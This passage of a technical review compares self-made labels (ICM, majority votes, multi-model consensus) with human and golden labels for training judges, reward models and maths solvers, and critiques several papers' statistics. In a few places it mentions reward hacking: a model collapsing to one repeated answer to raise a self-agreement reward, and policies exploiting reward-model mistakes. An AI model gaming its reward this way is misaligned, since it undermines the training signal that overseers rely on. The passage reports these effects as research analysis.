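DPO has no separate scores to carry this information. With definite labels, its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, even if the label was nearly a coin toss. *VPO* (2024) replaces definite labels with target probabilities based on vote counts. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is then lowest at a gap of about 4 nats for a target of 0.6 and about 46 nats for a target of 0.99. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each pair's loss by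 the difference in votes between the two answers.

The ICM-to-DPO recipe uses neither method, although ICM's probabilities could supply the weights. Weighting the labels this way would reduce the influence of those that fit poorly with the rest. It would do little about wrong labels that are consistent with each other, because they fit well and would get high confidence.

### Fixed or renewed labels

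In the ICM experiments on standard benchmarks, the labels are final before fine-tuning begins. Standard DPO also uses a fixed dataset, though *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes online variants that generate new pairs as the model changes. The reward-model route keeps the labels fixed but generates new responses during training. In majority-vote training, the current model usually writes new answers and votes on them at every step, so both the responses and the labels change.

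Fixed labels can become less useful as the model improves. Twenty steps into a majority-vote run, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's new solutions using the original model's majority answers. These old labels were almost as accurate as the current model's majority answers, which were correct on 35% of questions compared with 33% for the old labels. But the old labels produced only 63% of the update that correct labels would have produced, while the current ones produced 98%. The update from the old labels also pointed slightly further from the correct direction.

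Renewed labels have a different problem, because the model can influence its own target. If the model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, it can increase its reward by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that training with renewed majority votes could end in collapse. Majority labels calculated in advance from a fixed version of the model kept training stable, with comparable performance.

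These findings are compatible. Wilson and colleagues measured a single update, and an update that is 63% as large in the right direction may mostly just slow progress. Shafayat and colleagues looked at whole training runs, in which a changing target has time to go wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues found a similar trade-off for judges, with fixed labels helping on large datasets but sometimes hurting on small ones. A compromise is to renew the labels only between rounds, as Prasad and colleagues do, so that the model can't change its target during a round.

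## Judging answers: self-made labels against human and golden labels

Wen and colleagues used ICM's labels to train models to judge answers, and compared these models with ones trained on golden or human labels. The differences were mostly small, but how much they mean depends on the task, because the answer keys vary widely in quality.

### Four tasks with Llama models

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K-verification and Llama 3.1 70B for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. GSM8K-verification and TruthfulQA each had 2,560 training examples, and Alpaca had 2,048. Wen and colleagues averaged these results over three runs. The fourth task, author gender, uses pairs of blog posts.

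| Task | Source of the answer key | ICM | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | The known final answer, plus Claude 3.5 Sonnet's check of the steps | 77.0% | 78.1% with golden labels |
| TruthfulQA | The benchmark's own key | 90.9% | 92.0% with golden labels |
| Alpaca | Majority vote of four people | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |
| Author gender | What the bloggers stated about themselves | 79.7% | 80.5% with golden labels; human annotators got about 60% |

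ICM scored 1.1 points below golden labels on both GSM8K-verification and TruthfulQA. That is about 33 of the 2,971 test solutions and 11 of the 1,000 test answers, and a different sample of test items could easily produce a gap of that size. "Matches golden labels" is therefore a fair description at this amount of training data. However, golden labels did better when Shrivastava and colleagues used 30,000 examples, and the leaked answer key somewhat raised the TruthfulQA score.

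Golden labels may also have a small advantage on GSM8K-verification that is unrelated to mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the steps for both the training and test labels, and presumably made the same kinds of mistakes in both. If it tends to reject correct solutions that use an unusual method, a model trained on its labels can learn to reject them too, and will score higher on the test as a result.

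With the 8-billion-parameter model, ICM did moderately worse than golden labels on TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the method improves as pretrained models get more capable. A smaller model plausibly has less knowledge to bring out, but the evidence comes from two sizes of one model on one benchmark.

ICM also beat the commercial chat versions of Llama by a wide margin on all three main benchmarks, but this comparison is less informative than it sounds because the chat models were prompted zero-shot, while ICM's models were fine-tuned for the specific task. Wen and colleagues add in their blog post that, to their knowledge, Meta had not trained the chat model directly on these tasks.

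### One annotator against a vote of four

Alpaca is the only one of the three main benchmarks where ICM came out ahead, and its 2.5-point lead amounts to about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. ICM's results varied by about 0.7 points between runs, but repeated runs on the same test set don't measure how much the choice of test items affects the gap. That effect depends on how often the two models' answers differ, which Wen and colleagues don't report. If the answers differed on a fifth of the comparisons, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time.

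The human labels probably come from a dataset that Dubois, Li and colleagues built for research on human feedback and described in *AlpacaFarm*. They showed crowd workers two responses to the same instruction and asked which was better. Of 34 candidates from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, they kept the 16 who agreed with an author's choices more than 70% of the time. Labelling 10,000 pairs cost $3,000. The test key may have a related source, since *AlpacaEval*, a toolkit for comparing chatbots automatically, includes 650 examples that were each labelled by four people. The match isn't exact, though, because ICM's test set has 933 comparisons.

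An accuracy of 68% is better than it looks when people disagree this much. Suppose each of four annotators independently picks the better response 70% of the time, and the researchers drop pairs on which the four split evenly. A perfect judge would then agree with the majority label on about 89% of the remaining pairs, and a fifth annotator would agree with it on about 65%. The 70% figure is hypothetical, but Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their annotators 65% of the time, which they considered high. ICM and the human-label baseline probably both perform about as well as a single annotator.

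The human-label baseline was trained on one label per pair, while the test key combined four. Using four labels per training pair would remove some of the noise and probably improve the baseline. At 30 cents a label, this would raise the cost for 2,048 pairs from about $600 to about $2,500, which is affordable, but Wen and colleagues didn't try it.

The design may also favour human labels. If the same kind of annotator supplied the training labels and the test key, a model trained on those labels can learn preferences the annotators share, such as a liking for longer answers. ICM relies instead on the pretrained model's concept of "more helpful and harmless". Its small lead is therefore decent evidence that self-made labels can replace cheap crowd labels on this sort of task, but not evidence about whether they can replace carefully made ones.

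### Guessing a blogger's gender

The posts in the gender task came from the Blog Authorship Corpus, an academic dataset. Wen and colleagues hired five annotators through the freelancing site Upwork. The annotators, all native speakers with a lot of experience in reading and writing, labelled 100 test pairs and 48 training pairs.

The annotators scored 60%, but with only 100 test pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Even the top of that range is well below the model's 80%, so the model is clearly better at this task than they were. They may have had little practice, though, and people who had studied a few hundred pairs with the answers might do better.

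The annotators were right on just 53.8% of the training pairs. Wen and colleagues used these labels in a few-shot prompt as their human-supervision baseline, so the baseline was hardly different from a prompt with random labels. Shrivastava and colleagues found that random labels made the model do worse on this task than a zero-shot prompt, so it isn't surprising that ICM did much better than the human labels.

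The comparison supports only the claim that a model's own labels are the better choice when human labels contain almost no information and the model already has the ability. Many of the tasks that worry AI safety researchers are probably less extreme. An expert who reviews a long proof might be right 80% of the time but miss the same kind of error every time. The expert's labels would then be informative but systematically biased, and we can't tell from the gender task whether ICM would beat them.

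The size of ICM's gain is also uncertain, because Shrivastava and colleagues measured higher zero-shot accuracy on these blog posts and couldn't reproduce ICM's result.

### Reward models and the number of pairs

For a more demanding comparison, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on 512 or 5,000 pairs of chatbot responses, starting from either Claude 3.5 Haiku or the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. They compared ICM's labels with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

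| Starting model | ICM, 512 pairs | ICM, 5,000 pairs | Human labels, 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63% | 69% | Slightly below ICM |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74% | 79% | Above ICM |

ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat 512 human labels by 15.2% with Haiku and 6% with Sonnet. Wen and colleagues consider this the relevant comparison for tasks where unlabelled pairs are cheap but human labels are too expensive to collect in large numbers.

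But the comparison changes the number of pairs as well as the source of the labels. The reported figures allow a rough estimate for equal numbers of pairs. With 512 human labels, the Sonnet reward model had an accuracy of 73% to 75%, depending on whether the reported margins are percentage points or relative improvements. ICM reached 74% with 512 pairs, so its advantage with Sonnet seems to come entirely from having about ten times as many examples. With Haiku, 512 human labels gave 54% to 60%, compared with 63% for ICM, so the self-made labels also seem to have been better for the same number of pairs.

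More examples are still an advantage if they are free. Wen and colleagues expect accuracy to keep rising with more unlabelled data, but it may not, since most of the label-free methods that Shrivastava and colleagues tested gained nothing from larger datasets.

Sonnet did better when trained on 5,000 human labels. The difference was clearest on Chat-Hard, a set of deliberately difficult chat comparisons, and on a debiased version of the maths set. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on both, while Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. A reward model can therefore have a respectable average score and still fail to tell good responses from bad ones in the hardest cases. Reinforcement learning is likely to reach such cases because it searches for responses that score well.

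Wen and colleagues explain the result by saying that the model's existing abilities limit an unsupervised method, while good external labels can teach it something new. They still expect unsupervised methods to do better once models surpass people at most of the tasks in question. The results with Claude don't yet support this expectation, because ICM had a slight lead with the weaker model but fell behind with the stronger one. On TruthfulQA, however, the gap between ICM and golden labels closed with the larger model.

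One possible explanation is that a stronger model is better both at labelling and at learning from 5,000 good human labels. Which effect is larger would depend on how much the human labels add to what the model has already learned. The prediction could then hold for tasks like guessing gender, where human labels add little, and fail for mathematics, where someone can check the answers carefully.

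### The training method can matter more than the labels

Research on a different kind of reward model suggests another reason for caution about human-label baselines. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before naming the better one. Their method makes its own labels but doesn't use ICM.

During training, the model judges each pair eight times. ConsistRM averages these verdicts, adds the average of the labels it gave the same pair earlier in training, and uses the sign of the total as the new label. A verdict that matches the label gets a reward of 1, and one that doesn't gets −1. If the total is zero, the pair gives no reward. Critiques that support the chosen label and are among the most similar to the model's other critiques of the pair get a bonus of 0.1.

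Liang and colleagues compared this with training on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference labels, using two models from the Qwen3 family. These are the average scores on five benchmarks for reward models:

| Training | Source of labels | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Human | 67.8 | 70.7 |
| GRPO | Human | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| GRPO with majority votes | Self-made | 69.5 | 71.7 |
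| ConsistRM | Self-made | 71.0 | 73.5 |

Fine-tuning on the human labels made both models slightly worse, while GRPO with human labels made both better. The two methods differ by about two points, which is more than ConsistRM's lead over GRPO with human labels. So a label-free method that beats one kind of training on human labels might lose to another. On Alpaca, Wen and colleagues used fine-tuning for both ICM's labels and the human labels, which keeps the comparison even, but the human labels might have done better with a different method.

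ConsistRM's lead also depends partly on how JudgeBench, one of the benchmarks, is scored. A verdict counts as correct only if the model gives the right answer in both orders of the two responses. This favours models with stable verdicts, which is what ConsistRM trains for. For the 4-billion-parameter model, JudgeBench accounts for almost the entire lead. On the other four benchmarks, ConsistRM averages 74.7 and GRPO with human labels averages 74.5. The 8-billion-parameter model's lead is spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

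Liang and colleagues used human labels to select the training data, although they present the method as free of them. They removed every pair on which the model agreed with the human label in all eight attempts, leaving 12,000 to 13,000 pairs for these two models. The filter probably didn't give ConsistRM an unfair advantage, because it removed the pairs on which self-made labels were most reliable. But anyone without human labels would need a different filter, and the results might change.

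### Two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet

A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better assistant, so Wen and colleagues also trained two assistants from the Claude 4 Sonnet pretrained model. They used a reward model trained on ICM's labels for one and a reward model trained on human labels for the other. The reward model from Claude 4 Opus, a larger model from the same generation, then scored the assistants' answers.

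The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. That result depends on how many prompts of each kind the benchmark has, and someone who mainly wants help with programming would prefer the assistant trained on human labels.

The lower maths scores fit the reward models' results, but the chat scores are harder to explain. The reward model trained on human labels did better on Chat-Hard, yet the judge gave higher chat scores to the assistant trained with the self-labelled one. Perhaps telling very similar responses apart matters little in ordinary conversation, or perhaps the judge's ratings are biased.

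Wen and colleagues don't say how Anthropic trained the judge. If it learned from human preferences like those behind the human-supervised assistant, it would probably share that assistant's biases, and a draw would be an impressive result for ICM. If it learned largely from labels written by AI models, it might favour answers that Claude models already tend to rate highly. This is a real possibility for safety in particular, because Anthropic developed constitutional AI, which replaces human labels of harmfulness with AI feedback. In that case, the label-free assistant's higher safety score would be weaker evidence for ICM.

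A judge from outside Anthropic would reduce this problem, though it would have its own preferences. Maths and code don't need a reward model, since researchers can check maths answers against known solutions and run code against tests. For chat and safety, people would have to rate the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. That would bring back the errors and disagreements of human labels, but the source of the judgements would be clear.

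### From "outperforms" to "equal on average"

The first version of the ICM paper, from June 2025, made a stronger claim about a different pair of assistants. It reported that both the reward model and the assistant outperformed their human-supervised counterparts. The January 2026 version has a new experiment that differs in almost every part of its design.

| | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
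| Model behind the assistants | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Model behind the reward models | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Training pairs for the label-free reward model | Nearly 400,000, of which ICM labelled 6,000 | 5,000, all labelled with ICM |
| Reinforcement learning episodes | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reward model | Claude 4 Opus's reward model |
| Reward models on RewardBench | 75.0% without human labels, 72.2% with them | Human labels ahead on average |
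| Assistants | Label-free one wins 60% of comparisons | Equal on average |

In the June experiment, ICM labelled only about 1.5% of the pairs. Wen and colleagues trained a first reward model on those, used it to label the rest, and trained the final reward model on all the pairs. The experiment therefore tested ICM combined with ordinary self-labelling. The reward model and the assistant also came from different versions of Haiku, which Wen and colleagues called an oversight.

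Both June assistants were weak by commercial standards. The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 92% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 2.4 points and a 60% win rate to about 0.4, so removing the human labels produced roughly a sixth of the improvement that Anthropic's full training produced. Wen and colleagues attribute the public model's lead to much longer training on a much larger dataset, with a reward model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

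Too much changed at once to say why the advantage disappeared. The stronger starting model is a likely reason, since human labels also overtook ICM in the reward-model tests when Sonnet replaced Haiku. Longer training may also have contributed, because an assistant trained for 12.5 times as many episodes has more chances to learn its reward model's mistakes.

The January result is the better guide to current models, but the summary by Wen and colleagues on Anthropic's alignment blog still includes the stronger claim that the Haiku assistant outperforms a similarly trained human-supervised one.

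Alizadeh and colleagues followed the June recipe on a smaller scale, using about 199,000 moral judgements and a reward model based on Mistral, an open-weight model. ICM labelled 4,000 of the judgements, and a first reward model labelled the rest. The final reward model was between 71.3% and 75.4% accurate on held-out judgements, close to the accuracy of the one trained on human labels. After 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, the label-free assistant won 71.7% of its comparisons with the human-supervised one.

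This is a surprisingly large win for an assistant whose reward model was reportedly only about as accurate as its rival's. The account of the comparison leaves out who or what picked the winners. The judge may have responded to something other than moral accuracy, such as style or length, so the 71.7% is weak evidence that self-made labels produce a better assistant.

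## Solving problems: self-made labels against supervised training

Maths problems are a good test of whether self-made labels help a model produce right answers as well as judge them, because a program can check each final answer without relying on a judge's preferences.

### ICM with DPO on school mathematics

The most direct test of ICM for this purpose is *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization*, a self-published article from August 2025. It turns ICM's labels on GSM8K solutions into preference pairs for DPO and reports results for two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B and Google's Gemma3-1B. OptiLLMBench, the last benchmark in the table, tests optimization and logical reasoning.

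| Model | Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Arena Hard | OptiLLMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 63.2 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 51 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | ICM with DPO | 66.0 | 6.67 | 8.4 | 54 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GRPO | 64.2 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 53 |
| Gemma3-1B | None | 41.0 | 0.0 | 84.4 | 18 |
| Gemma3-1B | ICM with DPO | 45.6 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 44 |

"None" marks models that were not trained in this experiment. The article calls these models "base", but its sample command for training Gemma starts from the instruction-tuned version, so they are probably not pretrained models in the sense used here.

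The article concludes that ICM with DPO outperforms human-supervised training and improves mathematical reasoning by up to 11%. The 11% is relative, since Gemma's gain of 4.6 points is about 11% of its original score of 41.0.

Some scores fell. On Arena Hard, Qwen lost almost a third of its score after ICM with DPO and about two fifths after GRPO. Training a very small model only on primary-school sums may well make it worse at open-ended requests, whatever the source of the labels. On AIME, Qwen's correct answers fell from three out of 30 to two. The article describes this as preserved performance, which is fair in that a difference of one problem means very little.

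Gemma's original Arena Hard score of 84.4 is hard to believe. It would mean that a model with 1 billion parameters was about seven times as successful as Qwen at difficult open-ended requests, then lost 77 points through light training on maths. The article mentions only "some decline" in general reasoning. A misplaced digit is more likely. If the true score were 8.4, for example, the loss would be only 1.4 points. The Gemma result on this benchmark is unusable until someone repeats the evaluation.

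Gemma's score on OptiLLMBench rose from 18 to 44, a far larger gain than on maths. The article attributes this to abilities transferred from Qwen to Gemma. The gain could also come from Gemma learning to format its answers in a way the scoring program recognizes, which would raise its score without improving its reasoning.

### Nine problems out of 500

The claim to beat supervised training depends on the 1.8-point gap between 66.0 and 64.2 on MATH-500, which is 9 problems. If two models have true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and each answers its own random sample of $n$ problems, the standard error of the gap is

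$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For these scores, that is about 3.0 points. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 1.8 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point lead for GRPO to an 8-point lead for ICM.

| Comparison on MATH-500 | Gap in points | Gap in problems | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ICM with DPO against GRPO | 1.8 | 9 | 3.0 |
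| Qwen, ICM with DPO against no training | 2.8 | 14 | 3.0 |
| Qwen, GRPO against no training | 1.0 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma, ICM with DPO against no training | 4.6 | 23 | 3.1 |

This calculation is too cautious in one respect. Both models answered the same 500 problems, so a paired test can count only the problems that one model solved and the other missed. A 9-problem lead would pass the usual 5% threshold in an exact paired test only if there were at most 17 such problems, for instance 13 that only the ICM model solved and 4 that only the GRPO model solved. Two separately trained models with accuracies of around 65% will normally differ on many more than 17 out of 500.

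Gemma's gain is more likely to be real. It would pass a similar test if training changed the result on no more than about a quarter of the problems, which is plausible. The article doesn't report how often the models' results differed, so nobody can run either test from the published scores.

AIME is far noisier. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, a paper about using agreement between models to pick out correct answers, gives 95% confidence intervals for this kind of score. With only 30 problems, an accuracy of 36.7% on AIME 2024 had an interval from 20% to 53%. With 500 problems, an accuracy of 95.2% on MATH-500 had an interval from 93% to 97%. (The interval would be wider for a model in the middle of the range, about 4 points either way at 64%.)

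None of these figures account for variation between training runs. A second DPO run with a different random seed would produce a slightly different model, and the article doesn't give results for repeated runs.

### What was the supervised baseline?

The article describes GRPO as a method based on human preferences, with reward models trained on human feedback. But GRPO can use any reward, and the article names neither the preference data nor the reward model. The README for codelion's ICM code doesn't mention GRPO. The trained model is available as codelion's *Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-mlx-fp16 / model.safetensors*, but its weights don't show which reward was used to train it.

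The meaning of the comparison depends on the missing information about where the reward came from. If it came from a model trained on human preferences, the baseline was human-supervised but a poor choice for maths because of the risk of reward hacking. If it came from comparing answers with GSM8K's answer key, the baseline used a checkable reward, and the claim about human preferences is wrong.

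In either case, the supervised baseline was weak. GRPO raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 5 problems, so it may have had no effect. Beating this baseline doesn't show that a label-free method can beat supervised training that works. The article also has no GRPO result for Gemma, so the comparison is between one run of each method on one model.

### Who labelled the solutions, and how many?

It is also unclear which model made the labels. The article's text names Qwen3, but its sample command runs ICM with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The command may be only an illustration, since it limits the run to 1,000 examples. The page for codelion's *Qwen3 0.6B ICM DPO mlx fp16*, a converted copy of the trained model, lists Qwen3-0.6B-Base as the model's ancestor but has no information about the training data.

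If Qwen3-0.6B wrote and labelled the solutions, its gain would be self-improvement. If the larger model did, the gain would come from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case a maths specialist with more than ten times as many parameters. A comment in the article's list of settings does refer to "teacher outputs". Distillation would also make the gain depend indirectly on human supervision, because developers usually train instruction-tuned maths models on worked solutions and known answers.

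Gemma's result is distillation, whichever Qwen model made the data, because another model wrote its preferred solutions. The gain might therefore come mostly from those solutions rather than from ICM's labels. To separate the two effects, someone could train Gemma on the same pairs with the labels shuffled, or fine-tune it on Qwen's solutions without selecting among them.

The article's label count is also inconsistent with its search limit. It reports 70,336 labelled solutions but a limit of 500 search steps. In the published version of ICM, each step adds at most one label, so a search that starts with 20 labels (the default in codelion's code) would end with at most 520, less than 1% of the data. At the rate Wen and colleagues measured on GSM8K-verification, 500 steps would add only about 130 labels.

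The 15,432 preference pairs require at least 7,716 labelled solutions, because eight solutions to one question give at most 16 pairs. A single 500-step search couldn't have labelled that many. Perhaps codelion ran at least 15 searches on separate batches. Or perhaps the program labelled most of the solutions in some other way, in which case the experiment would mostly be testing something other than ICM.

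The article used 8,792 training questions from GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems and 1,319 test problems. That total matches the two sets combined, although codelion's code selects only the training set by default. This doesn't invalidate the scores in the table, because none of them is for GSM8K and ICM doesn't need the answers. But GSM8K's test problems can no longer serve as unseen problems for these models.

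The article demonstrates a working pipeline from ICM to DPO, and the resulting models didn't get worse at MATH-500. It doesn't establish that the pipeline beats supervised training.

### Preferring the most common answer

Stronger evidence supports a related idea, training a model to prefer the answers it gives most consistently. Prasad and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each problem and paired one that reached the most common final answer with one that reached the least common. They dropped problems where fewer than half of the solutions agreed.

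For a chosen solution $y^+$ and a rejected solution $y^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -w \log \sigma\big(\beta g(y^+) - \beta g(y^-)\big) - \frac{\alpha w}{|y^+|} \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x), \qquad w = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

The first term is the DPO loss multiplied by a weight $w$, with the model from the start of the round as the reference. $V$ is the number of votes for a solution's final answer, and $k$ is the number of solutions. If five of eight solutions reach 42, two reach 40 and one reaches 36, the pair consists of a solution that reaches 42 and the one that reaches 36, and its weight is $(5-1)/8 = 0.5$. If the pair's answers had four votes and two votes instead, the weight would be 0.25.

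The second term rewards the model for making the chosen solution more probable, which ordinary DPO doesn't require. $|y^+|$ is the solution's length in tokens, which keeps long solutions from dominating. Prasad and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.5. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one in ICM's score.)

They started from the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained it for two rounds, with new solutions and votes in the second. The supervised comparison used the same kind of loss, but in each pair the chosen solution had the correct answer and the rejected one had a wrong answer, and every pair had a weight of 1. The table shows accuracy with one answer per problem on GSM8K's test set and on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, from which MATH-500 is drawn.

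| Training | Source of the signal | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, zero-shot | – | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Preference pairs from a reward model | ArmoRM, an existing reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Fine-tuning on majority answers | Self-made | 56.7% | 17.0% |
| Weighted preference pairs | Self-made | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Preference pairs from known answers | Answer key | 64.3% | 20.3% |
| Pairs from known answers and votes | Both | 66.6% | 20.5% |

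Training on the self-made pairs raised accuracy by 22.7 points (300 problems) on GSM8K and by 5.3 points (263 problems) on MATH. These gains are much too large to be due to chance. Training on the answer key got only 5 more problems right on GSM8K and 30 more on MATH. Those differences are smaller than their standard errors, about 1.9 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH, so the two kinds of training are statistically indistinguishable.

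Training on both self-made labels and the answer key gave the highest scores, but it beat the answer key alone by only 31 problems on GSM8K and 8 on MATH. These leads are too small to settle whether self-made labels add much once answers are available. The combined run also trained on extra model-written problems, so it had more data as well as more kinds of label.

### Some of the gain came from getting started

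Part of the 22.7-point improvement probably reflects a weak starting point. A pretrained model with a zero-shot prompt may ramble or fail to state a final answer, and almost any training on complete solutions will help with that. The results don't include a few-shot baseline, which would have shown how much of the improvement a few worked examples in the prompt could achieve.

Majority voting accounts for only part of the gain. The untrained model scored 51.8% on GSM8K when the majority answer from eight attempts at each problem was used. The trained model scored 63.9% with a single answer, so it had learned to do more than reproduce its earlier majority answers. On MATH the difference was smaller, 19.7% compared with 18.2%.

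Fine-tuning on majority answers without any rejected solutions reached only 56.7% on GSM8K, which suggests that rejected solutions are useful too. They show the model mistakes it tends to make, which it can't learn from good solutions alone.

The weights made a smaller difference. With a weight of 1 for every pair, accuracy after two rounds was 62.6% on GSM8K and 18.7% on MATH, about a point lower than with the weights. But with a majority vote over eight answers from the trained models, the unweighted version was a point ahead on MATH after the second round, although Prasad and colleagues say that the weighted loss was better in all cases.

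### Known answers still did some of the work

The training pairs contained no known answers, but Prasad and colleagues used known answers to tune the method. They set aside about 800 problems from each dataset and used accuracy on these to choose the settings, the saved version of the model and the minimum share of votes.

The minimum share matters a lot. On MATH, they tried four values for the first round:

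| Minimum share of votes | Training pairs | Chosen minus rejected accuracy | MATH test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 14.5% |
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

A stricter threshold gives more accurate pairs but fewer of them. The pairs were most accurate at 70%, yet training on them achieved almost nothing. Someone without any known answers might easily pick this threshold because it looks safest. Tuning the threshold takes far fewer known answers than supervised training, a few hundred rather than thousands, but even those would be unavailable on a task that nobody can check.

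High thresholds also select problems that are already fairly easy for the model. In the first round on MATH, about 600 of the original problems went into training, plus 1,200 written by the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. Training on known answers could use 2,700 of the original problems, because one correct solution among several wrong ones is enough to make a pair. The clearest practical advantage of an answer key is that the model can learn from a rare correct solution, which a vote would treat as a mistake.

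The method also worked on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles about, for example, who lives in which house. Accuracy rose from 11.6% to 18.1% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B model, slightly above the 17.2% of the 70-billion-parameter version. However, the lead was only 9 puzzles, and only the small model had trained on the test puzzles, without their solutions. About three quarters of the gain came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard puzzles, it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%. There is no supervised result for comparison because the solutions aren't public.

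These results support training on consistent answers, but they are only indirect evidence for ICM, which searches for labels that fit together across problems instead of counting votes on each one. Nobody has compared ICM with vote counting as sources of preference pairs for the same model and problems.

### Agreement between different models

A model can misunderstand a problem in the same way every time it answers. The majority answer is then wrong, and training on it reinforces the mistake. One remedy is to ask other models. Liu measured how strongly errors were correlated across five benchmarks, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the answers are always wrong together. The average was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for different models in the Qwen family, and 0.47 for models from different developers.

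Liu then used agreement to choose training data. A model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems. Liu kept up to two solutions per problem that reached a target answer and fine-tuned the model on them. The target was the model's own majority answer, the consensus of three other models, or the known answer. This is simpler than reinforcement learning because the "reward" only decides which solutions stay in the training set. The table shows the change in accuracy in points. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

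| Model | Target answer | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Other models' consensus | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Known answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | Own majority | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | Other models' consensus | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
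| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | Known answer | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

On MATH-500, training the smaller model on the consensus target recovered most of the gain from training on known answers, while training it on its own majority answer recovered about a quarter. Liu concludes that a weak model reinforces its own systematic errors and that other models help correct them.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Liu trained each version only once and seems to have used fewer than the 500 problems in MATH-500. On 500 problems, a change of 1.5 points would be 7.5 problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model's starting accuracy of 50.5% would be 252.5 correct answers. All the MATH-500 figures fit a test of 200 problems. The GPQA changes fit a test of 150 questions, but not the full set of 198.

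If there were 200 problems, the consensus target beat the model's own majority by 6 problems and lost to the known answers by 2. The standard error of such gaps is about 5 percentage points, or 10 problems, ignoring the fact that the methods were compared on the same problems. The ranking for the smaller model could easily change in a second run.

For the larger model, however, the model's own majority did slightly better than the consensus on MATH-500 and GPQA. Liu writes that consensus matches or exceeds the majority on every benchmark, but this holds only if one ignores differences of about half a point. On GSM8K, known answers gave the smallest improvement even though they are by definition the most accurate target, which is another sign that the comparison is noisy. The safest reading is that all three targets helped the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model by a similar amount.

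The gains also depended on how much room the model had to improve. When Liu tried the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which already scored about 76% on MATH, even training on the known answers didn't help. A tie between self-made and golden labels on such a model would not be evidence about the quality of the labels.

The explanation for the smaller model's result is uncertain too. Two of the three other models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B, are larger and specialize in maths. The consensus may have been better simply because its members were better at maths. Training on just one member's answers would help separate the benefit of a stronger teacher from the benefit of agreement.

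### Mistakes that several models share

Different models can still agree on a wrong answer, and Liu gives a formula for how often a whole group will do so. Suppose $M$ models have average accuracy $a$ and error correlation $\rho$, and a model that errs gives a particular popular wrong answer with probability $s$. Then

$$P(\text{all agree on the popular wrong answer}) = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

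The product is the probability that all the models are wrong, and $s^M$ is the probability that they then choose the same wrong answer. For four models with an accuracy of 60% and $s = 0.5$, the probability of both is 0.16% if errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.47, the formula gives about 1.1%, seven times as much.

On 6 of 198 GPQA questions, four models from different developers all gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. Two of the six answers were right but in a format that the scoring program didn't accept. In one of the genuine errors, all four models gave the energy of a chemical reaction per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. A consensus reward would treat such an answer as certain, because the votes look the same as they would for a correct one.

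The rate was much lower on MATH-500, at about 0.4%. School and competition maths may therefore suit training on agreement unusually well, because a calculation usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Results from maths benchmarks could overstate how well the method works in subjects where experts and textbooks share conventions.

### Qwen models can improve with random rewards

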